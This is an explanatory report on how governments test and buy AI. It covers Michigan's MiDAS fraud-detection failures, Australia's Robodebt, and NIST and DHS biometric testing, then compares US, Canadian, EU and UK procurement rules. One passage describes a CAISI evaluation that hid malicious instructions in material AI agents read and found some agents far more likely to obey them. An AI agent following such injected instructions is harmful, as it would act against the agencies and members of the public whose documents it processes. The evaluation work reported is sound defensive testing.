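HealthCare.gov's failure was obvious within hours because almost nobody could use the site. A system that makes wrong decisions can run much longer before its failure is obvious, because each person it harms sees only their own decision letter. For almost two years, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide on its own who had committed fraud, and most of the software's findings were wrong.

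### How Michigan's software found fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and the state's technology department said it needed no human intervention.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how the software compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases. When the records did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account. According to a federal appeals court, the software recorded fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to log in. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty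 of four times the amount, so someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, reported on a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while drawing benefits. She had to report her pay each week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported what she earned each week. If she earned $250 one week and $150 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for each, so her total would have been right but neither week would have matched her employer's report. The software treated the mismatch as fraud, and Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name.

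Fraud of this kind requires an intentional false statement, and a mismatch is not evidence of intent. Treating a mismatch as fraud was a design fault, so only validation would have caught it. MiDAS also seems to have had a fault that verification could have caught. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a serious problem with importing data, which often left the software without the information it needed to assess a case.

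### What the reviews found

The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* came out in February 2016, more than two years after the system launched. By then the agency had said that staff would double-check the software's findings. Several reviews produced different error rates because they covered different cases.

| Who reviewed the cases | Which cases | Result |
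|---|---|---|
| Judges hearing appeals, as reported by the Auditor General | Fraud findings that claimants had appealed | Judges upheld 8% |
| The agency, in a partial review in 2016 | About 22,000 findings made by the software alone | 93% involved no fraud |
| The agency, in figures from August 2017 | 40,195 findings made by the software alone | 85% were wrong |
| The agency, in the same figures | 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part | 44% were wrong |

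The 93% figure, which news reports usually quote, came from the agency's own partial review, as Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reported. Some reports, such as Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), wrongly credit it to the Auditor General. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it is based on nearly twice as many cases. It also fits the count in the AI Incident Database, whose page on the system's developer, *Fast Enterprises*, lists more than 34,000 people falsely accused.

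Of the findings that staff took part in, 44% were wrong, which should concern agencies that plan to rely on human review. Comparing this rate with the software's does not show how much the staff helped, because their cases may have been easier or harder.

The judges' figure is the weakest guide to the overall error rate, because innocent people are more likely to appeal and some cases that judges did not uphold went back to the agency for another decision. Even so, the appeals could have alerted the agency to the problem much earlier. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, months before staff began checking the findings.

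A small test before launch would have been enough to reveal the software's errors. If an evaluator had run the software on old claims and asked experienced staff to investigate ten of its findings, picked at random, eight or nine would probably have turned out to be wrong.

### The people accused

The agency's letters gave no reason for the accusation, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group. Some people did not learn they had been accused until the agency took money from their wages or tax refunds. In a second audit, in April 2016, state auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Claimants who did not know the reason could not point out the software's mistake, so the agency lost its easiest way to learn about errors.

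Bridge Michigan reported that one woman near Detroit declared bankruptcy and that an electrician received a demand for $13,000 shortly before Christmas. Carmelita Colvin, who had two degrees in criminal justice, lost a job offer from a sheriff's office because of a false fraud charge, according to Undark.

In 2017, Michigan settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to stop automated fraud findings and review earlier cases one by one. A separate class action, brought under the state constitution, was not settled until 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared $20 million, an average of less than $7,000 each. The private contractors who had built the system paid four people a total of $180,000. That is about 0.4% of the $47 million purchase, so the fear of lawsuits probably gives vendors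 little reason to test more carefully.

The agency also had a financial interest in the penalties, which went into a special state fund for running the unemployment system. An evaluator working for the agency would have been reporting a fault that brought it money. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin had called for an audit of the fund.

### The same system, seven years later

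MiDAS failed in the opposite direction during the pandemic. In April 2020 a developer changed the order in which it handled claims, and until 19 May it could make a first payment before a separate program, Fraud Manager, had screened the claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had also moved all its fraud investigators to other work. An outside report estimated that the state paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion between March and October 2020 on claims that probably involved stolen identities. These details come from the agency's reply to state auditors, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023).

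The programming error caused an unknown share of that loss, and it would have been easy to find. A tester could have filed a suspicious claim after the change and checked whether the system held the payment. But the agency was changing MiDAS in a hurry because Congress had just created new benefits.

The agency told the auditors that it could not make changes quickly because its system was old and it depended on the vendor. Its director, Dale (2023), wrote that a $78 million replacement from Deloitte would give the agency easier access to its own data. If the agency had trouble getting its data, an outside auditor would probably have had more trouble, unless the contract guaranteed access.

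### Robodebt and the unlawful rule

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took each person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight.

Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have been working throughout, even though they earned nothing while on benefits and were entitled to them. The government told people to disprove such debts, often with payslips that were years old.

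As with Universal Credit, the code would have passed verification, but validation with real payslips would have exposed Robodebt's false debts. The Universal Credit calculator followed a valid regulation, however, while Robodebt's rule was unlawful. Entitlement depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and the law did not let the government assume a debt from average earnings.

Australia's Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, called it "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to ministers left this out, so the people who decided did not hear the warning, as with Phoenix. An independent evaluator would have needed to ask for the legal advice, which a team hired only to test software might not think to do.

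Robodebt had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people by the time a federal court approved a settlement in 2021. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of disputes over algorithms, counts Robodebt and the main Michigan class action among the cases where the challengers obtained full access to the evidence. In both cases, they obtained it years after the harm.

The Michigan and Australian systems are not a fair sample of what governments buy, because people learned about them when they failed badly enough to cause lawsuits and inquiries. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have independently evaluated few of the AI systems that governments use in employment and welfare. Nobody knows how many untested systems work well, or how many make smaller, unnoticed mistakes.

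### How NIST tests face recognition

Agencies that buy face recognition can consult published tests of competing products, which Michigan could not do for its system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs these tests and has done this kind of work for decades in biometrics and other fields. Developers choose whether to take part, so NIST does not select which systems it tests.

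A developer sends its software to NIST in a form that NIST can run but not easily read. NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developer has never seen, so the developer cannot tune the product to them. The photographs include police mugshots and pictures from visa applications and border crossings. NIST publishes the error rates under the developer's name, even when the results are bad.

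The tests measure two kinds of mistake. A false negative means the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, which could lock a genuine claimant out of a benefits account. A false positive means it matches photographs of two different people, which could let a thief into the account or lead police to the wrong suspect. An agency can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, so it needs to know both rates.

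In 2019 NIST published a study of how 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers performed on different demographic groups. When the software compared two photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. If an agency set a product to allow one false match in 10,000 attempts by white impostors, a hundredfold difference would mean one in 100 for another group.

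The size of the gap depended heavily on the product. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms had no measurable gap in false positives. An agency could therefore avoid much of the problem by comparing these gaps before signing a contract and choosing a better product. A vendor's average accuracy figure would not have revealed the gaps.

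Old test results can mislead because the products change fast. NIST reported that the best face recognition software failed in 4% of searches of a large photograph collection in 2014 and in 0.2% in 2018. A buyer has to check that NIST tested the version on sale.

This method suits face recognition because whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer. It would be much harder to apply to MiDAS, where the right answer depended on the claimant's intent and on records that might be wrong.

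### Tests with real people and cameras

NIST's face tests use stored photographs, but an agency's system has to take its own. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests photo capture at a site in Maryland, where volunteers walk up to the equipment as travellers would.

In 2018 the department tested 11 commercial camera systems on 363 volunteers, and researchers scored all the pictures with the same matching algorithm. People with darker skin generally took longer to get through and received weaker matches, but skin tone had almost no effect on accuracy with the most accurate camera system. An agency could therefore buy a matching algorithm with excellent NIST results, use it with a poor camera and get worse results for some groups.

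Performance also depended on the conditions of use. In 2020 the department tested six camera systems with ten matching algorithms on volunteers with and without face masks, a test few buyers would have thought to request before the pandemic. The typical combination identified about 93% of people without masks but 77% of people with them. The best combination still identified 96% of people in masks.

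Remote identity checks are harder to test because people use their own phones in their own homes. The applicant usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. In a programme that began in 2023, DHS separately tested whether products could spot a forged document, match the selfie to the document, and tell a live person from a mask or a photograph. Testing the steps separately shows a buyer which one is weak. But genuine applicants have to pass all three, so if each step wrongly rejected a different 4% of them, the whole check would reject about 12%.

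A study for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, tested five complete identity-verification products on 3,991 people. Two of the products worked equally well for every group, within the margin of error. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. A buyer who looked only at fairness would have missed that one of the two fair products rejected about 10% of genuine users. At that rate, a benefits agency with a million applicants would have to check about 100,000 of them some other way.

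### NIST's wider AI tests

In July 2026 NIST began to extend the approach to other uses of AI. According to NIST (2026), one group of participants in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) supplies a task and data that nobody else has seen. Another group submits AI models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. A model therefore cannot score well by having memorised the answers in training. NIST publishes each model's scores by name, with a measure of uncertainty.

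The programme is at an early stage. It started with results from one model and three image-based tests, none of which is much like deciding a benefits claim. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests cover the control of tiny electronic devices called quantum dots (641 trials), variations in human genes (10,000 trials) and events that threaten public safety (3,000 trials).

The public safety test comes closest to evaluating something a city might buy. NIST scores it with a formula that gives fixed weights to missed events and false alarms. A fire service most worried about missing a fire would choose different weights from a control room that already gets too many false alarms, so the model with the best score may not suit both.

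Agencies may gain the most by supplying data. A state could give NIST a set of closed benefits cases and learn how leading models handle them without building a laboratory. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect such data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government records. But NIST will choose early data suppliers partly by how easily it can include their tests, and messy case files are unlikely to be the easiest to include.

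The state would also need correct answers to score the models against. If Michigan had used its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, a model that repeated MiDAS's mistakes would have scored very well. Someone would first have to reinvestigate the cases, which is slow work that NIST cannot do for the state.

Developers choose whether to take part, so a buyer can compare only the products that appear in the results.

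### What CAISI offers a buyer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates the large general-purpose models that many vendors build on. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI tested agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models.

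That result is useful to an agency whose software will read letters and attachments from the public, because anyone could hide an instruction in them. It does not show how often the software would misread a payslip. NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* also lists a preliminary assessment, by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. An assessment of hacking ability is mainly evidence about national security. A buyer can use it to decide what a model should be allowed to connect to, but not to judge whether the model will treat claimants correctly.

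A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would expand CAISI's role by having it license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems against set criteria. But the draft concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An assessment of those risks would be of little use to a benefits office.

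### What a central test cannot settle

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the system and setting that the evaluator examined. The record should name the configuration, the users, and who makes the final decision. If any of these changes, someone should review the finding again. They note that one model might both draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check. NIST likewise warns that scores on AITE's tasks may not carry over to new data or new tasks.

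Limits this strict would make central tests nearly useless if agencies had to start testing again every time. Agencies would do better to use the central test to rule out bad products, then spend their own testing money on what is particular to their use. A face recognition product that does badly on clear visa photographs is unlikely to do better on blurred ones, so an agency that works with blurred photographs can rule it out and test only the products that did well on the clear ones.

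The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows that police can make serious mistakes after the software has run. Police investigating a shop theft ran a face from a blurry security video through the software, which returned Williams's driving licence photograph. They put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. The contractor picked Williams, who was innocent. The police system used algorithms from developers that had taken part in NIST's tests. Those tests could help a buyer estimate how often the software would suggest the wrong person, but not predict that police would treat a suggestion as enough to build a case on.

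To find such faults, an evaluator has to follow real cases through the whole process. *Applied and Filtered* did this with five years of a public employment service's decisions, looking for differences between groups at each stage of recruitment. The system was already in use, so the study came too late to protect the people in those records. An agency can get some of this evidence earlier by testing a new system on past cases, or by running it alongside staff without letting it make decisions.

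Michigan has reason to try this. By March 2026 the state was using AI to help process food aid cases, Route Fifty reported, and critics had already brought up MiDAS. A central test might show how accurately the AI reads a payslip, but not what happens to a family when the payslip and the employer's figures disagree. That depends on whether a caseworker looks into the difference before the state stops the family's food aid.

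## What testing do government rules for buying AI require?

A US federal agency must test an AI system before using it to help decide benefits claims. This requirement binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Michigan's food aid system. Canada's federal government and the European Union also have binding rules, while Britain relies mostly on guidance. None of them would require a buyer to have an outside body test a benefits system before launch.

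### What US agencies must test

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies in numbered memoranda. A memorandum binds the agency, but the vendor has to do only what the agency puts in the contract. Weapons and other national security systems have separate rules.

The Biden administration issued the first two memoranda in 2024. M-24-10 required agencies to conduct tests under realistic conditions for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Someone who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to review the evidence. Agencies also had to check whether the AI worked worse for some demographic groups. M-24-18 covered agencies' contracts for buying AI.

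President Trump's administration replaced both in April 2025. The new memorandum on using AI is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It merged the two categories of risky AI into one, called high-impact AI, and kept the testing duty and the waivers, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. It dropped the separate duty to check whether AI performs unequally across groups. This is a loss because NIST found large gaps of this kind in some face recognition products and almost none in others.

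AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Software that recommends ending a claimant's benefits would normally qualify, but a chatbot that drafts press releases would not. An agency could argue that its software isn't a "principal basis" because caseworkers make the decisions and the software only helps. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that staff took part in were wrong, which is a good reason to reject that argument.

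The agency must test a high-impact system before using it, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If it cannot get the source code, model or data, it must use another method. It can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases to run. An agency should rely on vendor-run tests only when it has no alternative, because the vendor sees the test before reporting its own score.

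The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone inside the agency but outside the project has to review it before an official accepts the risk. The reviewer can have considerable technical independence, but works for the organisation that wants the system and has no protected budget. Teresa Fryer was in much the same position at CMS before HealthCare.gov launched. The memorandum at least requires an official to sign for the risk, as Marilyn Tavenner did at CMS.

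Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must report its waivers publicly and stop using AI that does not comply, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction*. The procedure is reasonable, but the chief AI officer is the wrong person to grant waivers because the officer is also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI.

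Small, short pilots can be exempt too, if the chief AI officer certifies them. Some flexibility makes sense because agencies need pilots to learn how a system behaves. But if a pilot decides real claims, people can lose their benefits, which harms them about as much as it would under a fully deployed system.

Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the practices to high-impact AI already in use. There is little public evidence of how well they did so. Agencies write and publish their own yearly lists of AI uses and summaries of waivers. The lists can show that an agency says it tested a system, but not what the test involved or how many errors the agency found. No civilian office judges these systems one by one and reports to Congress, as DOT&E does for major weapons.

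### What the other two memoranda add

OMB issued M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI that calls for testing terms in contracts, on the same day as M-25-21. M-25-22 gave agencies 270 days to revise their purchasing procedures, according to Federal Budget IQ. The test that M-25-21 requires before launch depends on those contract terms, because by then the contract has already determined whether the vendor must cooperate.

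In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, or M-26-04, added requirements for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. It carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy only LLMs that meet two "unbiased AI principles", one on truthfulness and one on ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. LLMs under free, open-source licences are exempt, as are those a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

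M-26-04 relies on vendors to describe their own products. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. A vendor's documents may describe how the developer tested the model in general, but not how the model behaves in one agency's configuration.

### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written its own AI clause, 552.239-7001, for vendors that sell through the contracts it runs for other agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that does not require formal rulemaking first. The clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Officials who manage existing contracts can also add it to them.

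Under the clause, the government can run automated tests of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary for private buyers, this right covers the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. The vendor must use best efforts to provide the tools for these tests.

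The requirement to test the system in use is the most valuable part of the clause. Suppose an agency instructs a model to summarise each payslip in two lines, and the summary sometimes leaves out overtime. The model could score excellently in the vendor's own tests, and only a test of the agency's configuration would reveal the fault. Automated tests would still not show whether a busy caseworker notices the missing overtime.

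However, the clause gives agencies the right to test without requiring them to do so. M-25-21 requires testing for high-impact systems, and the clause makes that testing easier to carry out. For other systems, testing depends on whether someone in the agency has the time and skill to do it.

The government can also suspend use of the LLM at any time. The programme office may be reluctant to do this if its staff have come to rely on the system. The right would be more useful if the agency decided before launch what error rate would trigger a suspension.

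The vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases the model's bias, weakens its guardrails, or makes its answers less accurate or truthful. The notice must explain how the vendor evaluated the change and what harm it found.

The seven-day period for telling the agency about a problem starts only when the vendor identifies it. If an update on 1 March made the model worse at reading payslips and the vendor noticed on 20 March, it could wait until 27 March to tell the agency. By then caseworkers would have used the worse version for 26 days. A vendor that does not monitor its product may never identify the problem. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned vendors that they would need monitoring good enough to catch subtle changes. An agency would be safer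 repeating its own tests every week or after every update.

The clause gives agencies more warning when a vendor replaces a model. The vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model while the old one still works, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the model, the vendor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. Zava cites Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A vendor that took the full five business days would have left an agency 54 days to test the replacement, which is enough to rerun an existing set of tests but probably not to design one from scratch.

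### What changed between the drafts

GSA published an informal draft in March 2026 and a revised draft in June, which received more than 75 comments. The table is based on the March draft (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) and on lawyers' and reporters' accounts of the later versions.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that a vendor supplies or uses under a GSA contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where the LLM is incidental | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including office tools |
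| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | The vendor must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity; the ban on embedding partisan judgments is gone |
| Government tests | Allowed at any time; the vendor must provide the tools | Still allowed at any time | Still allowed; the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
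| Notice of a harmful change | Seven days after identifying it | Seven days after identifying it | Seven days after identifying it |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The accuracy requirement was fairly weak at first, then strict, then weak again. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, pointed out that the June wording removed any excuse based on commercial practice. The final version requires vendors to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy and flags uncertainty. A vendor can meet that standard and still sell a model that makes serious mistakes, since no developer can promise that an LLM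 will always be right. An agency that needs a particular level of accuracy should therefore set a maximum error rate in the contract, such as one misread payslip in 200, and specify which payslips it will use to check.

The narrower scope was a good answer to complaints about the March draft, but it leaves out some risky products. The final clause covers face recognition software only if it is sold as part of a product with an LLM. The law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause does not apply when only the contractor uses an LLM, on its internal systems.

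In the June draft, vendors also won the right to leave trade secrets out of the documents they must supply, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. Letson and colleagues list source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) among the exempt material.

### What vendors and scholars objected to

Vendors complained mainly that GSA would hold them responsible for models they did not control. According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called this irrational and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. It also argued that GSA had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, made a milder version of the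 first argument in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that its members could not guarantee that another company's model was neutral, or force that company to reveal the steps behind an answer.

Developers had the opposite complaint. Nvidia argued that the duties should fall on whoever handles government data, since a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see any. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers. Each group had a fair point about its own position, but if GSA had accepted both, nobody would have been responsible for the finished system.

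GSA compromised by keeping the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause but requiring only best efforts to vet subcontractors. The duties pass to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had also asked for a phased timetable, but GSA put the clause into effect about three weeks after releasing the final text.

Vendors' lack of control over someone else's model is a convincing reason not to make them guarantee its accuracy, as GSA wanted, but a much weaker reason to object to testing. Palantir may not know how a model works, but it can still let an agency run test cases through the product it sells. An agency has more reason to test a product if the vendor cannot guarantee the accuracy of the model inside it.

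Some companies warned that the terms might drive them to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. Agencies buying from them that way would lose the clause's testing rights unless they negotiated similar ones themselves.

Critics outside the industry worried more about what the government would test for. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She considered the requirement unworkable both technically and as a contract term. Part of it remains, because vendors must still supply documents about those principles on request. Tillipman also sees a tension between protecting government data and keeping vendors willing to sell.

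Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political misuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

These concerns are serious because the government can also keep its tests secret. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal them only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a vendor. Keeping test questions secret is sensible, and NIST also hides its test data, but NIST tells developers what it measures. A vendor that does not know what counts as ideological content cannot fix it, and cannot easily tell whether an official has suspended its product for political reasons.

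### Canada: peer review by outside experts

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers systems they have developed or bought since April 2020 that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. National security systems are exempt.

A department begins with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers topics including the people affected, the data and how easily the department could reverse a decision. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (minor, brief and reversible effects) to Level IV (severe and permanent effects). The department fills in the questionnaire itself but must publish the result, so outsiders can at least challenge an answer that looks too optimistic.

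Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias and other faults that could make the results unfair. It must also consult at least one outside source of expertise at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. These sources can include an academic, a specialist from another government body or a contractor with relevant skills. A department can also satisfy the consultation requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

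The directive calls this peer review. It is weaker than IV&V because the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The reviewer also does not have to run the system and may see only documents. This is similar to how the Phoenix executives used S.i. Systems, which interviewed only people the executives had approved.

Since 2023, departments have had to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. Had this rule applied to Phoenix, the deputy minister and the unions could have read at least a summary of Gartner's warning before launch.

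The directive sets no minimum score for a system, and a bad review does not block a launch. The deputy head of the department must approve a Level III system. The Treasury Board, made up of ministers outside the project, must approve a Level IV system, which is more than either the US memoranda or the GSA clause requires. The directive has no waiver procedure like the US one.

Canadian departments must also keep the right to test proprietary software, including each released version, and to let outsiders audit it when necessary. They therefore have a good reason to refuse a contract that forbids testing.

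### The European Union: the vendor usually checks itself

The EU's AI Act binds vendors directly, whatever their contracts contain. It treats AI as high-risk if a public authority uses it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, end or reclaim them. Many uses in policing, migration and employment are also high-risk. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

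For most of these uses, the provider, usually the system's developer, does the checking. It must test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It then compares its documents and procedures with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies. A product that wrongly reclaimed people's benefits could therefore reach a public agency with no outside check. This is even less independent than internal IV&V, for which IEEE prefers checkers who did not build the system.

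Biometrics are the main exception among the uses that the Act lists. If the provider has not fully applied recognised European standards, or none exist, an outside organisation called a notified body must assess the system. Governments designate these bodies, much as some American proposals would have states license evaluators. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead. A provider that has fully applied the standards can choose to assess its own system.

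These rules would cover software used to search for an unknown face, like the software Detroit's police used before they arrested Robert Williams. They would not cover software that only confirms the identity of someone logging in, even though it can lock people out of their benefits. AI in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through that assessment.

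A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk after all, for example because it only prepares information for a human decision. The provider must record its reasons and register the system, and it cannot use this exception if the system profiles people. The provider of a system that reads payslips for caseworkers could plausibly claim the exception, even though the caseworkers' decisions would depend on whether the system had read the payslips correctly.

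Public agencies that use high-risk AI must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator. Before first use, they must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. This assessment covers who the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, but it does not require the agency to test the system.

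A national regulator can let a system into use before its assessment is complete, but only for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. In an emergency, the police can start using a system before asking for permission. If the regulator then refuses, the police must stop using it immediately and discard the results. This is stricter than the American waiver because the regulator, not the agency using the system, makes the decision.

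The Act originally applied most of these requirements from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless the systems' design changes significantly before then. An agency buying a benefits system in December 2026 should therefore put the tests it wants in the contract. The EU's optional model clauses for buying AI can help with the drafting.

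### The United Kingdom: guidance with a legal duty behind it

Britain has no law that requires a department to test AI before buying it. The government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement advise buyers to assess the data and a system's likely effects early, and to avoid products they cannot examine. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises departments to involve purchasing staff from the start and to manage an AI system throughout its life. The cross-government testing framework adds methods for checking a system before and after launch.

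All of this is guidance, so a department can skip a test without a waiver. However, central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record can describe the tests a department carried out, but publishing it does not ensure that those tests were adequate.

Older laws impose firmer duties. Data protection law requires organisations to assess the impact before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied that duty to live face recognition, which the police had used to scan crowds in Cardiff.

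The software's maker had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of its training data. The judges accepted that this might be understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. The force had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The force had therefore breached its duty, although the court had no clear evidence that the software was biased.

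The ruling gives British buyers a strong legal reason to test for bias and prevents them from relying entirely on a vendor's assurances. But it is a poor substitute for a testing rule, because it came about three years after the police started using the software, and because the duty concerns equality, so a system that made the same mistakes for everyone could satisfy it.

### How the rules compare

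| Rule | Systems covered | Who tests | Must anyone independent be involved? | Who can waive the test | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21: binding on federal agencies | High-impact AI | The agency, sometimes with the vendor running the test | Yes, a reviewer from inside the agency but outside the project | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency must stop using AI that does not meet the requirements |
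| GSA clause: binding on vendors through the contract | LLMs bought through GSA contracts | The agency, if it chooses to | No | Nobody needs to, because testing is optional | The government can suspend use |
| Canada's directive: binding on most federal departments | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | The department | Yes, expert reviewers from Level II upwards, chosen by the department | No waiver procedure | No automatic stop, but Levels III and IV need senior approval |
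| EU AI Act: law, with most high-risk duties delayed | High-risk AI | The provider | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | A national regulator, temporarily | The provider must correct or withdraw the system, and users must suspend it if they see a risk |
| UK guidance: advisory, backed by equality and data protection law | AI in government generally | The department | No, though *Bridges* treats independent verification as one way to check for bias | Nobody needs to, because it is only advice | The department decides, unless a court or regulator steps in |

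These rules also differ on whether they cover ordinary software, such as the simple averaging formula used in Robodebt. The EU's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the American memoranda exclude much the same systems. Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based systems, so a department using Robodebt's formula there would have to assess its impact, test it for unfair results and, above the lowest impact level, publish an expert's review before sending anyone a debt notice.

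## What access does an evaluator need, and how can a contract secure it?

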